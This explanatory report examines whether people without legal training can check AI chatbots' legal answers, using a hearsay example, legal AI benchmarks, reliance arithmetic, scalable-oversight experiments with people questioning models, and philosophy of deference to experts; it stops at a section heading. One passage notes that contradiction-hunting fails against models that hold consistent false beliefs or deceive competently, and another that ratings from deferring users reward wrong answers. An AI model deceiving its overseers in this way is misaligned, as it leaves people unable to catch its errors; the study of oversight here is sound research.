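# Relying on AI for legal answers, and whether people can check them with research the AI directs

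## Why a legal answer is hard to check

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer legal questions in plain language, in seconds and often for free. Lawyers use them for research and drafting. People without a lawyer use them to learn their rights, write letters and prepare court papers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules that govern such tools in New York's courts, cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year. It also cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. For many people without a lawyer, the model is the only help available, since low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

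Clients don't usually check their lawyer's reasoning, because the lawyer is licensed, bound by a code of ethics and liable for bad advice. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chatbot's answer comes with no comparable safeguards, so the person who asked has to judge it. How hard that is depends on what is wrong with the answer.

### A hearsay question and three kinds of error

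A tenant falls on a rotten step outside her flat and sues her landlord for negligence. She has photographs of the rot but still needs proof that the landlord knew about it. She remembers hearing a neighbour tell him, a week before the fall, "The third step is rotten." The neighbour has since moved abroad. May the tenant repeat the remark in court?

The landlord's lawyer will object that the remark is hearsay. Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most American states follow closely, defines hearsay as a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who spoke. The neighbour spoke outside the trial, so whether the remark is hearsay depends on why the tenant offers it. If she offered it to prove that the step was rotten,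 it would be hearsay, because the jury would have to trust the neighbour's eyesight and honesty. But she has photographs to prove the rot, and she offers the remark to prove that the landlord had received a warning, which he had whether or not the neighbour was right. The remark is not hearsay for that purpose, so she may testify to it, and the landlord may ask the judge to tell the jury not to treat it as proof of the rot.

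An AI's answer to the tenant's question can be wrong in the authority it cites, the rule it states, or the way it applies that rule to the facts.

- **Authority.** The AI cites an appellate decision about warnings to landlords, and no such decision exists.
- **Rule.** The AI tells the tenant that any statement made out of court is hearsay. This drops the half of the definition on which her case depends.
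- **Application.** The AI cites Rule 801(c), quotes it accurately, and reasons that the neighbour spoke out of court, that the remark asserts the step was rotten, and that the remark is therefore hearsay and useless to her.

The tenant can detect an invented decision in minutes by searching for its name in a free database of cases. Williams describes citation checking as a defined task for which lawyers already have adequate tools. A misstated rule takes longer to detect, but she can compare the answer with the rule itself, which for Rule 801(c) is a single sentence. The comparison gets harder when the rule comes from a line of decisions, or when a later court has changed it.

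The tenant can't find the error of application by comparing the answer with the text of Rule 801(c), because the rule does not mention landlords or steps. She would have to know that negligence requires proof both of the defect and of what the landlord knew or should have known, notice that her photographs already prove the defect, and conclude that the neighbour's remark serves a different purpose from the one the AI assumed. If she could do all that, she probably would not have needed to ask. Everything she can easily look up is consistent with the faulty answer, since the rule exists, the quotation matches, and the neighbour did speak out of court. A search for "hearsay" together with "notice" would probably bring up the right answer on the first page, but she does not know to search for "notice".

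Williams makes a related distinction between errors of commission, which appear in the output and can be checked against the record, and errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the AI missed. Nothing in the output points to an omission, so a reader can find it only by redoing the research. The faulty hearsay answer contains both kinds of error, because its conclusion is false and it omits the purpose for which the remark is admissible.

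### Relying on an answer and overseeing it

The tenant defers to the AI if she adopts its answer because it came from the AI, without judging the reasons for it. Whether deferring hurts her depends on whether the answer was right. Researchers who study how people use automated tools sort the four possible outcomes under three terms.

| | The tenant accepts the answer | The tenant rejects the answer |
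|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** ("not hearsay, if you offer it to show the warning") | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The AI is wrong** ("hearsay, leave it out") | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance thus means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams notes that measuring it takes two rates, the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. A single accuracy score hides the difference, as a little algebra shows. Let *a* be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly, *r* the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person catches. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting one answer means giving the other, the person's final accuracy is

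*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Someone who always defers has *r* = 1 and *c* = 0, so she scores exactly *a*. A careful checker might catch half of the AI's errors but also reject one right answer in ten. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she scores 0.72 + 0.10 = 82%, slightly better than by deferring. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she scores 0.855 + 0.025 = 88%, seven points worse than by deferring. The better the AI, the better deferring looks on a test of accuracy, even though someone who always defers catches no errors.

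Two biases make errors harder to catch. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. A tenant with this bias might open a law school's page on hearsay, read that a remark offered to show its effect on the listener is not hearsay, and pass over the line because the AI had been so definite. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief. A tenant who believes the AI's answer might search for "is what my neighbour said hearsay", find page after page that defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement, and grow surer of the wrong answer with each one, even though she is researching honestly.

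Recchia and colleagues, whose main experiment had people research an AI's answers on contract law, evidence law and other subjects, treat these biases as obstacles to scalable oversight. AI safety researchers use this term for methods meant to let a weaker judge, such as a person, evaluate the output of a more capable AI. In the hearsay case, the tenant is the weaker judge. An oversight method would have to help her detect the faulty answer even though she could not have produced the right one, and keep working as AI systems improved and the questions grew harder. Even if deferring to the AI often led her to the right result, it would not help her detect a faulty answer.

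### How often the answers are right

The most detailed comparison of AI with practising lawyers is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. Large American law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025 the testers put the questions to ChatGPT and to three products built for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), while lawyers at a US firm answered them using any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing who or what had written it. The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. A combined score gave 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the cited sources and 10% to presentation. On that score, the AI products reached 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

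The lawyers scored 71% for accuracy alone, according to a press release that Alexi issued through Business Wire. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a law librarian's review of the field, instead compares their 69% with the products' accuracy, as if both measured the same thing. The 80% is an average of marks rather than the share of answers that were right. An answer earned three points if it was right with at most minor omissions, two if it reached the right conclusion with small errors, one if it reached the right conclusion with errors serious enough to cast doubt on the whole answer, and none if it was wrong or missing. A product that reached the right conclusion every time but always made small errors would still have scored 67%.

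The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI attributes the lawyers' lower average largely to short answers that left out elements of the reference answer. Those omissions matter less to someone who only wants to know whether she may testify. Some of the products' zeros came from technical failures rather than legal errors. The questions made the test easier by indicating which jurisdiction's law to search. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not drop. Vals AI discloses that it has a customer relationship with at least one of the vendors.

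A later, stricter test from the same company gives a much lower number. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), experts wrote 413 open-ended questions about US law, each with a model answer, supporting authorities and a checklist of items to mark as met or unmet. Thirteen models answered them using web search, case-law search and other retrieval tools. The answers were graded by an LLM whose grading the team had validated against attorneys. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. This does not mean that AI got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the questions are different, and an answer with the right conclusion and a small flaw, which would have earned two points out of three in the earlier test, may not count as fully correct here. Models that took more steps and made more tool calls were no more accurate.

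An AI's measured accuracy depends on the form of the question as well as the marking. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 items from ten areas of Colombian law. The best models did well on closed questions, which offer a fixed set of answers, but scored at most 0.45 for factual correctness when they had to write a legal analysis in their own words. The fluency and apparent relevance of an answer did not indicate whether it was correct. Human experts had not yet validated the scoring of the free-text answers, so the exact figure is provisional. Still, an AI's accuracy in an experiment with two-option questions may overstate how reliable it is for someone who describes a legal problem and gets a written answer.

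The most favorable result for AI comes from contract law, one of the subjects in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions of the kind that students bring to office hours, answered them, and then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of human and AI answers. The AI answers came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (ABA Journal, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*), and the researchers matched them to the human answers in length and structure (Stanford Law School, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*). The professors preferred the AI's answer 75.33% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

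That study measured which answers professors preferred, and many of its questions had more than one defensible answer, so a professor could prefer the clearer of two sound ones. But the professors were marking blind in their own subject, and they thought the AI less likely than a colleague to mislead a student. Together with the Vals results, this suggests that it is reasonable to believe the AI is usually right on a short, well-posed question in an established area of law. There is much less reason to believe this for a complete piece of research, for questions on which authorities conflict, or for any model that has to cite from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on recovering citations without search, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100. On the tasks that relied most on retrieval, 20 of the 21 gave specific but misleading answers more than 94% of the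 time. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced some of the confident fabrication but did not make the citations more correct.

### Errors that remain when the citations are real

Invented authorities have embarrassed lawyers in many courts, and legal publishers try to prevent them with retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question, so that the model can draw on texts that exist. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested three such products with 202 preregistered questions. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. The figures are dated, since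 the tests ran between March and May 2024. The team also deliberately chose difficult questions and did not offer the rates as estimates for everyday use.

The study's account of how the tools failed is less dated than its percentages. Magesh and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct and whether it is grounded in sources. They call an answer misgrounded if it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A reader who checked only that *Miranda* exists would miss the error.

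Many of the real failures would have passed the same check. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court held about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law and cited as support the case that had overruled it. Ask Practical Law AI misstated a hearsay rule. It correctly cited Rule 804(b)(2), which admits certain statements by people who believe they are dying, but added that the exception could in theory apply to any case that met its conditions. The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Someone preparing for a robbery trial would have found the rule at the cited number and, unless they read its opening words closely, would have taken the answer as confirmed.

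In other cases the tool misread the situation and looked for the wrong law. One bar-exam question was about an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a fatal crash. The legal issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. Vals AI found a similar failure in 2025, with a question about a "sponsor" who "sells through an unlicensed broker" in California. The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities law and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some lost marks because they took the question to be about real estate. A layperson reading a confident answer on real estate licensing would have had no reason to suspect that the question was about securities law.

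An AI can also cite a real authority for a rule that was once correct but has since changed. LLRX reports that OpenAI's model o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine on a law school exam. Under that doctrine, courts accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Search can correct this kind of error if the model uses it and the reader can tell that it did.

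Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. To find them, a user has to open the cited source, read and understand it, judge how much authority it carries, and compare it with the claim it is supposed to support. Each step requires some legal training, which the tenant does not have. Williams points out that existing studies of legal AI count failures but don't measure how likely people are to catch them.

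## Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Researchers on scalable oversight have measured how well people answer legal and other questions with help from a model that is often wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. People answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable model, and they got more right than the model did and more than they did alone. This looked like evidence that ordinary people can oversee an AI by talking to it, but a later look at the transcripts suggests a less hopeful explanation.

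### People and a model together

Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and someone then marks the results against what experts know. This design imitates a future in which AI systems are more capable than anyone who has to judge them, except that experts can still tell whether the answers are right.

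The two tasks both used multiple-choice questions with four options. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, largely from practice tests for school pupils, university students and professionals. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, which was not enough to read the whole story. The model, now long obsolete, had 52 billion parameters and was trained as a helpful assistant. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without any outside help. They could ask the model anything, reset the conversation to clear its memory, and see the correct answer after each question.

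| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for expert humans | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat its best solo score by about ten points on each task. On MMLU, according to their notes, they asked the model for facts and definitions before showing it the whole question, which one participant said "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, resetting the model in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. They learned to trust it on facts but distrust its long chains of reasoning.

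The scores come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group who had done far better than the others without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), since a person who outperforms the model cannot represent a non-expert. They acknowledge that this made it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails. On MMLU, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy. When the team pooled the four participants' answers, confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some participants had accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to doubt them.

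### What the transcripts suggest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and compared the conversations that led to right answers with those that led to wrong ones. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one (p = 0.013, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 1.3% of samples). They did best when they sent no messages. Participants who reset the conversation at least once, as cross-examination requires, were less likely to be right than those who never did.

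Bowman and colleagues had also repeated the experiment with a stronger model and shared those transcripts. Recchia and colleagues report in the longer version of their paper that the gap was wider there, at 3.61 messages against 5.80. On QuALITY, they found no significant difference in either dataset, and the averages in the original experiment were 4.53 messages for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones.

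Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which this report calls the know-or-defer rule. People who follow it need little or no conversation on the questions they know and mostly get them right, which fits the MMLU pattern. Because the person and the model know different things, the pair can score higher than either would alone, even if the person never evaluates the model's claims. The rule would have helped little on QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the whole story. Participants there often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it, so they could check some of its claims against the source.

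The scores allow a rough test. If a participant knows a share *k* of the MMLU answers and guesses among four options on the rest, her unaided score of 57.2% equals *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which makes *k* about 43%. If she takes the model's direct answer on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, she scores 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, but participants scored 76.8%, so they may have done more than defer there. The match on MMLU is partly luck. The calculation assumes that the model did as well on questions that stumped people as on the others, and it uses the model's score when asked directly. With the best-prompted scores, the predictions become 80% for MMLU and 77% for QuALITY, so only the QuALITY prediction fits.

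The link between long conversations and wrong answers doesn't prove that people followed the rule. People send more messages on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so the correlation could appear even if every message helped. Participants averaged more than four messages per question, so they often did more than ask once and accept the reply. The significance test also overstates the evidence, because it treats 399 answers as independent when they came from four people working on the same 100 questions. Recchia and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and claim only that the rule may explain some of the gains. Settling the matter would require knowing what each participant believed before asking and whether the model's own answer was wrong, as Recchia and colleagues recorded in their later experiments.

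In a more recent study of teamwork, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people added little of their own. Teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone scored slightly more than a third, a randomly chosen AI scored a little over half, and always choosing the team's best AI for each question would have scored about three quarters. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' proposals. The most common reason a team succeeded was that a person switched from a wrong first guess to an AI's correct answer. Even highly confident people kept their own answer only 38.1% of the time.

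### How the gain disappears

Simple arithmetic shows a weakness in the know-or-defer rule, whatever happened in 2022. For example, a person might face 100 questions, know 30 of them well enough to be right 95% of the time, and defer to the AI on the other 70.

| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 30 questions she knows | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Right answers on the 70 where she defers | 49 | 66.5 |
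| **The pair's total** | **77.5** | **95** |
| Gain over the AI alone | 7.5 | 0 |
| AI errors among the 70 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Errors she catches among the 70 | 0 | 0 |

If *k* is the share of questions she knows, *q* her accuracy on them and *a* the AI's accuracy, the pair gains *k* × (*q* − *a*) over the AI alone. The pair does better only if she is more reliable than the AI on the questions she answers. If the AI were right 99% of the time, she would lower the score by 1.2 points by still answering her 30 questions.

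She could avoid that loss by being stricter about what counts as knowing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) formalizes this choice for an AI that reports how confident it is. The person keeps her own answer when the AI's confidence is below a switch-point, the level at which the two are equally likely to be right, and takes the AI's answer above it. If the AI's confidence carries no information, she compares her own chance of being right with the AI's overall accuracy. She should then keep a hunch that has an 80% chance of being right if the AI is right 70% of the time, but not if it is right 95% of the time. As the AI improves, she should answer fewer questions herself. Once she should always defer, she and the AI together are exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

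### When overruling the AI pays

A person who does not know the answer can still examine the AI's reply and overrule it if it looks wrong. Whether she gains by this depends on how well she separates wrong answers from right ones. As before, let *r* be the share of the AI's right answers that she accepts and *c* the share of its wrong answers that she catches. On two-option questions, she beats the AI when the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she spoils:

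(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × (1 − *r*).

Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) gives the condition for overruling to pay:

*c* / (1 − *r*) > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The left side is the share of wrong answers she overturns divided by the share of right answers she overturns, and the right side is the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she must be more than 3 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. That threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 times at 99%. The careful checker from the previous section, who caught half of the errors and rejected one right answer in ten, has a ratio of 5, so overruling the AI helps her only if it is right less than 83% of the time. To improve on a 99% accurate AI, someone who catches half of its errors could overturn only about one right answer in 200. On questions with more than two options, she would have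 to do even better, because she might replace one wrong answer with another.

Most people in recent experiments have not met the condition. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction ended up more accurate than the AI. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants' final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, and the model they worked with was right 75% of the time, which puts their ratio below 3.

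A person who always defers to an AI that is 75% accurate scores 75%, and so does a person who corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 20% of its right answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends reporting people's responses to right outputs separately from their responses to wrong ones. It also warns against mistaking resistance to the AI for good judgment. Users who start out confident may be less willing to follow an AI that contradicts them, which helps them if the AI is wrong and hurts them if it is right.

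The condition can also be read as a rule about evidence. Before the tenant in the hearsay case looks anything up, the odds that her AI is right are *a* / (1 − *a*), or 19 to 1 if it is right about such questions 95% of the time. A search result should change her mind only if it is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Pages that define hearsay as an out-of-court statement turn up in either case, so even half an hour of finding them should leave her confidence unchanged, though confirmation bias will make them feel like support. The law school page on remarks offered for their effect on the listener would be unlikely to turn up if the AI were right, and could easily meet that threshold.

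### The argument for deferring

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds for believing that those reasons are good. He listed five sources of such grounds: the arguments the experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, evidence of bias, and track records, which he thought might be the best source.

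Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines how this debate carries over to machines. He discusses the track-record argument, which he credits to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. According to this argument, if a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach the truth by replacing your own reasons with its verdict, because giving your own reasons any weight risks making you less accurate. The argument needs four premises to apply to the tenant.

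1. On questions like hers, the AI is right more often than she would be without it.
2. She has good evidence that this is so.
3. Nothing she knows, or can find out in time, is strong enough to justify overruling it.
4. What she wants is the right answer to this question.

If all four premises hold, she should adopt the AI's answer, but each of them can fail. The argument does not require her to understand the answer, and she can accept it without being lazy or gullible.

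The first depends on what counts as a question like hers. An average over short, well-posed questions is weak evidence of how well the AI will answer one that involves two states' laws. Lange lists four conditions under which a user should withhold or revisit deference, the first of which is that the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the AI.

The second premise is harder to satisfy in law than in many other fields. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot determine whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. A statement can change from one to the other. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell. A novice who sees many such predictions come true has good evidence that the predictor has expertise she lacks. Legal answers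 seldom get such a clear test. The tenant may learn whether the judge lets her testify, but that is one ruling, and the judge may be mistaken. Many disputes settle, and if a letter frightens a landlord into paying, no court tests the legal claims in it. The tenant therefore has to rely on tests like those described earlier, in which lawyers mark many answers.

She can observe for herself how quickly and smoothly the AI replies. Goldman warned that these are unreliable signs of expertise even in a debate between people, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses show them too. Asking a second chatbot is better, but its agreement is weaker evidence if both learned the same mistake from the same texts.

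Lange's three other conditions bear on the third premise. A user should hold back from deferring if there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. The tenant is best placed to notice the last of these because she knows the facts of her case. If she asked about the neighbour's remark without mentioning her photographs of the rot, the AI answered without relevant evidence. She can mention them and ask again, as Lange suggests. But the conditions protect her only if she notices that one applies. If she mentioned the photographs and the AI still misapplied the rule, nothing in its reply would show her the error.

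The fourth premise may be too narrow. If the landlord's lawyer objects to the remark, the tenant will have to tell the judge why it is admissible, and a correct conclusion without reasons will not help her much. Lange similarly objects to complete deference because a user who replaces her own reasons with an opaque verdict may be left with no reasons.

Lange also objects that authorities overlook things, and that an AI's strong record can persuade users it has already taken their reasons into account. He adds that people can get stuck with a bad source, and that this is harder to notice when the source shows no hesitation and also shapes what else they see. He therefore rejects the view that an AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. He proposes a total evidence view, in which a person treats the AI's output as a strong reason and weighs it with her other reasons, but still defers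 to the AI by default.

In practice the two views usually recommend the same answer. If the AI is 95% accurate, weighing all the evidence leads the tenant to accept its answer unless her own evidence against it is stronger than 19 to 1. The views differ when she finds the law school page that contradicts the AI. On the total evidence view the page can change her mind, while on the replacement view she has already set aside the reasons it would add to. Lange's view is better for someone who weighs evidence well, since extra evidence, correctly weighed, does not make her less accurate on average. The warning against half-measures matters only because people weigh evidence badly. How much it matters is an empirical question that depends on how often people's reasons for overruling an AI meet the override condition.

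Lange concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities in his sense. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot answering a legal question probably falls short of that standard. But the tenant without a lawyer is choosing between the chatbot and her own guess, and she can reasonably prefer the chatbot even if it doesn't qualify as an authority.

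### Why an asker's good reasons to defer do not make her an overseer

If the tenant is right to defer, her acceptance of the answer still tells nobody else whether it is correct. Goldman proves the general point with a little probability theory. Suppose that an expert, X, believes a claim H, and that a second person, Y, agrees. The two beliefs together should shift an onlooker's odds on H by this factor:

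[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)].

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y can be exactly as reliable as X by copying all of X's beliefs, but even a thousand more followers like Y would add no evidence.

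Here the AI takes the place of X, and the person who checks it takes the place of Y. The second bracket becomes *r* / (1 − *c*), the chance that she accepts a right answer divided by the chance that she accepts a wrong one. This ratio is 1 for someone who always defers and 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, for the careful checker, whose approval is therefore some evidence that the answer is right. So the number of satisfied users is no evidence of whether a legal chatbot is reliable if those users deferred to it.

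A checker can help oversee an AI by flagging answers for a lawyer, even when she would get more answers right by deferring to the AI than by overruling it. Suppose the careful checker reviews 1,000 answers from an AI that is 95% accurate. She flags 25 of the 50 wrong answers and 95 of the right ones. If she always deferred, 950 answers would be correct and none would go to a lawyer. If she overruled the AI on all 120 flagged answers, the number correct would fall to 880. If she instead passed those 120 to a lawyer who judged them correctly, it would rise to 975, and the lawyer would find half of the AI's errors by reading 12% of its answers.

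A person who follows the know-or-defer rule provides some oversight, but only on the questions she knows. In the example above, where the AI is 70% accurate, she would correct nearly all of its nine or so errors on the 30 questions she knows. She would defer to it on the other 70, which are the questions she needs it for. Recchia and colleagues expect her advantage on the 30 to shrink, because future models will probably have more complete factual knowledge.

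That matters because developers use human judgments to train and evaluate models. Suppose the person in the example marks each of the AI's answers as right or wrong, and each question has two possible answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she approves all 70 answers on which she defers and about 20 of the 30 she can judge, for an approval rate of about 90%. Training on her ratings would discourage errors on subjects she knows, but on the rest it would reward wrong answers as much as right ones. A track record built from such ratings would also mislead anyone who later used it to support the second premise of the argument for deferring.

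Lange argues that conditional deference gives people a reason to keep humans in control that does not rest on moral or political values, because someone has to notice when the conditions fail. Not every user has to do this. A tenant may reasonably defer if lawyers or researchers regularly check samples of the AI's answers, much as a patient takes a medicine without repeating the trials. But those lawyers or researchers are then overseeing the AI, and their checks are useful only if they don't defer to it too.

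Collecting a person's judgment before they see the AI's answer can keep it from merely reflecting the AI's. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which people see the AI's advice and then decide. The improvement came from cases in which the AI was right. Tie-breakers tended to side with a correct AI, while people who received its advice were unlikely to change their own answer when the AI contradicted it. When the AI was wrong, the two arrangements did about equally well. The method also needs people who can form their own view, and the tenant could only guess whether her neighbour's remark is hearsay.

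## Questioning the AI and reading arguments for both sides

Someone who can't judge an AI's answer can still question the AI about it. The tenant could ask why the neighbour's remark is hearsay, start a fresh conversation to see whether the answer changes, or ask for the best argument that the remark is admissible. Recchia and colleagues tested such checks in a preliminary experiment. Half of the questions were about law, and participants could consult only the AI.

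### Chatting with a model that is right three times in four

The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for studies. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The law questions came from a preparation book for the American bar exam. The AI was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model now long obsolete. The researchers tested the model on every question beforehand and chose each person's four so that its direct answer was right on three and wrong on one.

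Participants first stated how probable they thought each option was, then chatted with the model for as long as they liked and stated their probabilities again. In a tutorial, they learned that the model was usually but not always right, along with the questioning techniques that participants in the 2022 experiment at Anthropic had recommended. They were not allowed to search the internet. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

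Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. The difference between 71% and 75% was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Most people would have done better to use the button in the chat window that put the original question to the model, and then copy the reply.

The probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. The researchers measured changes in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a step of a given size on this scale multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever it starts. The average step towards the model's answer was 1.51 when that answer was right, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and 0.80 when it was wrong, which multiplies them by about 2.2. So participants responded to some sign of whether the model was right, but on average they still moved towards its wrong answers.

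Each person faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, so there were 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%), whereas tossing a coin would have produced about half. Their overall score was 71%, so they must have overturned about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but overruling a model that is 75% accurate improves the overall score only if that ratio is above 3.

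### How people caught the model's errors

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant submitted the right answer even though the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right option during the chat, so a participant who deferred to it would have been right. Another 12 successes had little to do with questioning. In six of these, the participant learned nothing useful from the model; in four, the participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant; in one, the participant looked outside the chat; and in one, the participant already knew the answer. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or did both.

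Those 40 conversations show that some laypeople can evaluate an AI's claims by questioning it, at least when the AI is as erratic as this one. But they are only about a fifth of the 192 chances, and the researchers read only the successes. By the arithmetic above, participants also rejected about 100 right answers, and they may have found contradictions in those conversations too.

Suppose careful questioning exposes a contradiction in 40% of conversations about wrong answers and 10% of conversations about right ones. Finding a contradiction then multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 4, while finding none multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). If a model is consistent even when it is wrong, both percentages fall towards zero, and finding no contradiction is almost no evidence that the answer is right. People who still find the model's consistency reassuring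 will become more confident in its wrong answers.

This kind of questioning would not expose the error in the hearsay answer. The tenant might reset the chat and ask whether the neighbour spoke outside the trial, whether the remark asserts that the step was rotten, and whether Rule 801(c) covers out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. The AI would answer yes each time, and each answer would be true. Its mistake is to assume that she is offering the remark to prove the step was rotten, and she has no reason to ask about that. Recchia and colleagues expect the search for contradictions to fail against models that have consistent false beliefs or deceive competently.

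The team also tried to transfer people's methods of questioning to an AI. They showed the model one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and had it answer 72 new questions. Without a conversation to imitate, it scored 75% on these questions. Half of the participants knew in advance that they would earn £6 if their conversations raised the score by at least ten points. Nobody's conversations raised it that much, and knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on people's accuracy or on how much they trusted the model. A bonus for correct answers might work better, since this one depended on a later test that participants could not see.

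One participant's conversations came close, scoring 84.9%. They were unusually long, and Recchia and colleagues think the length gave the model a chance to revise its first answer, much as it does better when told to reason step by step. If so, the improvement came from the model correcting itself, not from a good way of judging its claims. The score was also the best of 192 attempts, so luck may have contributed.

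### An argument for each answer

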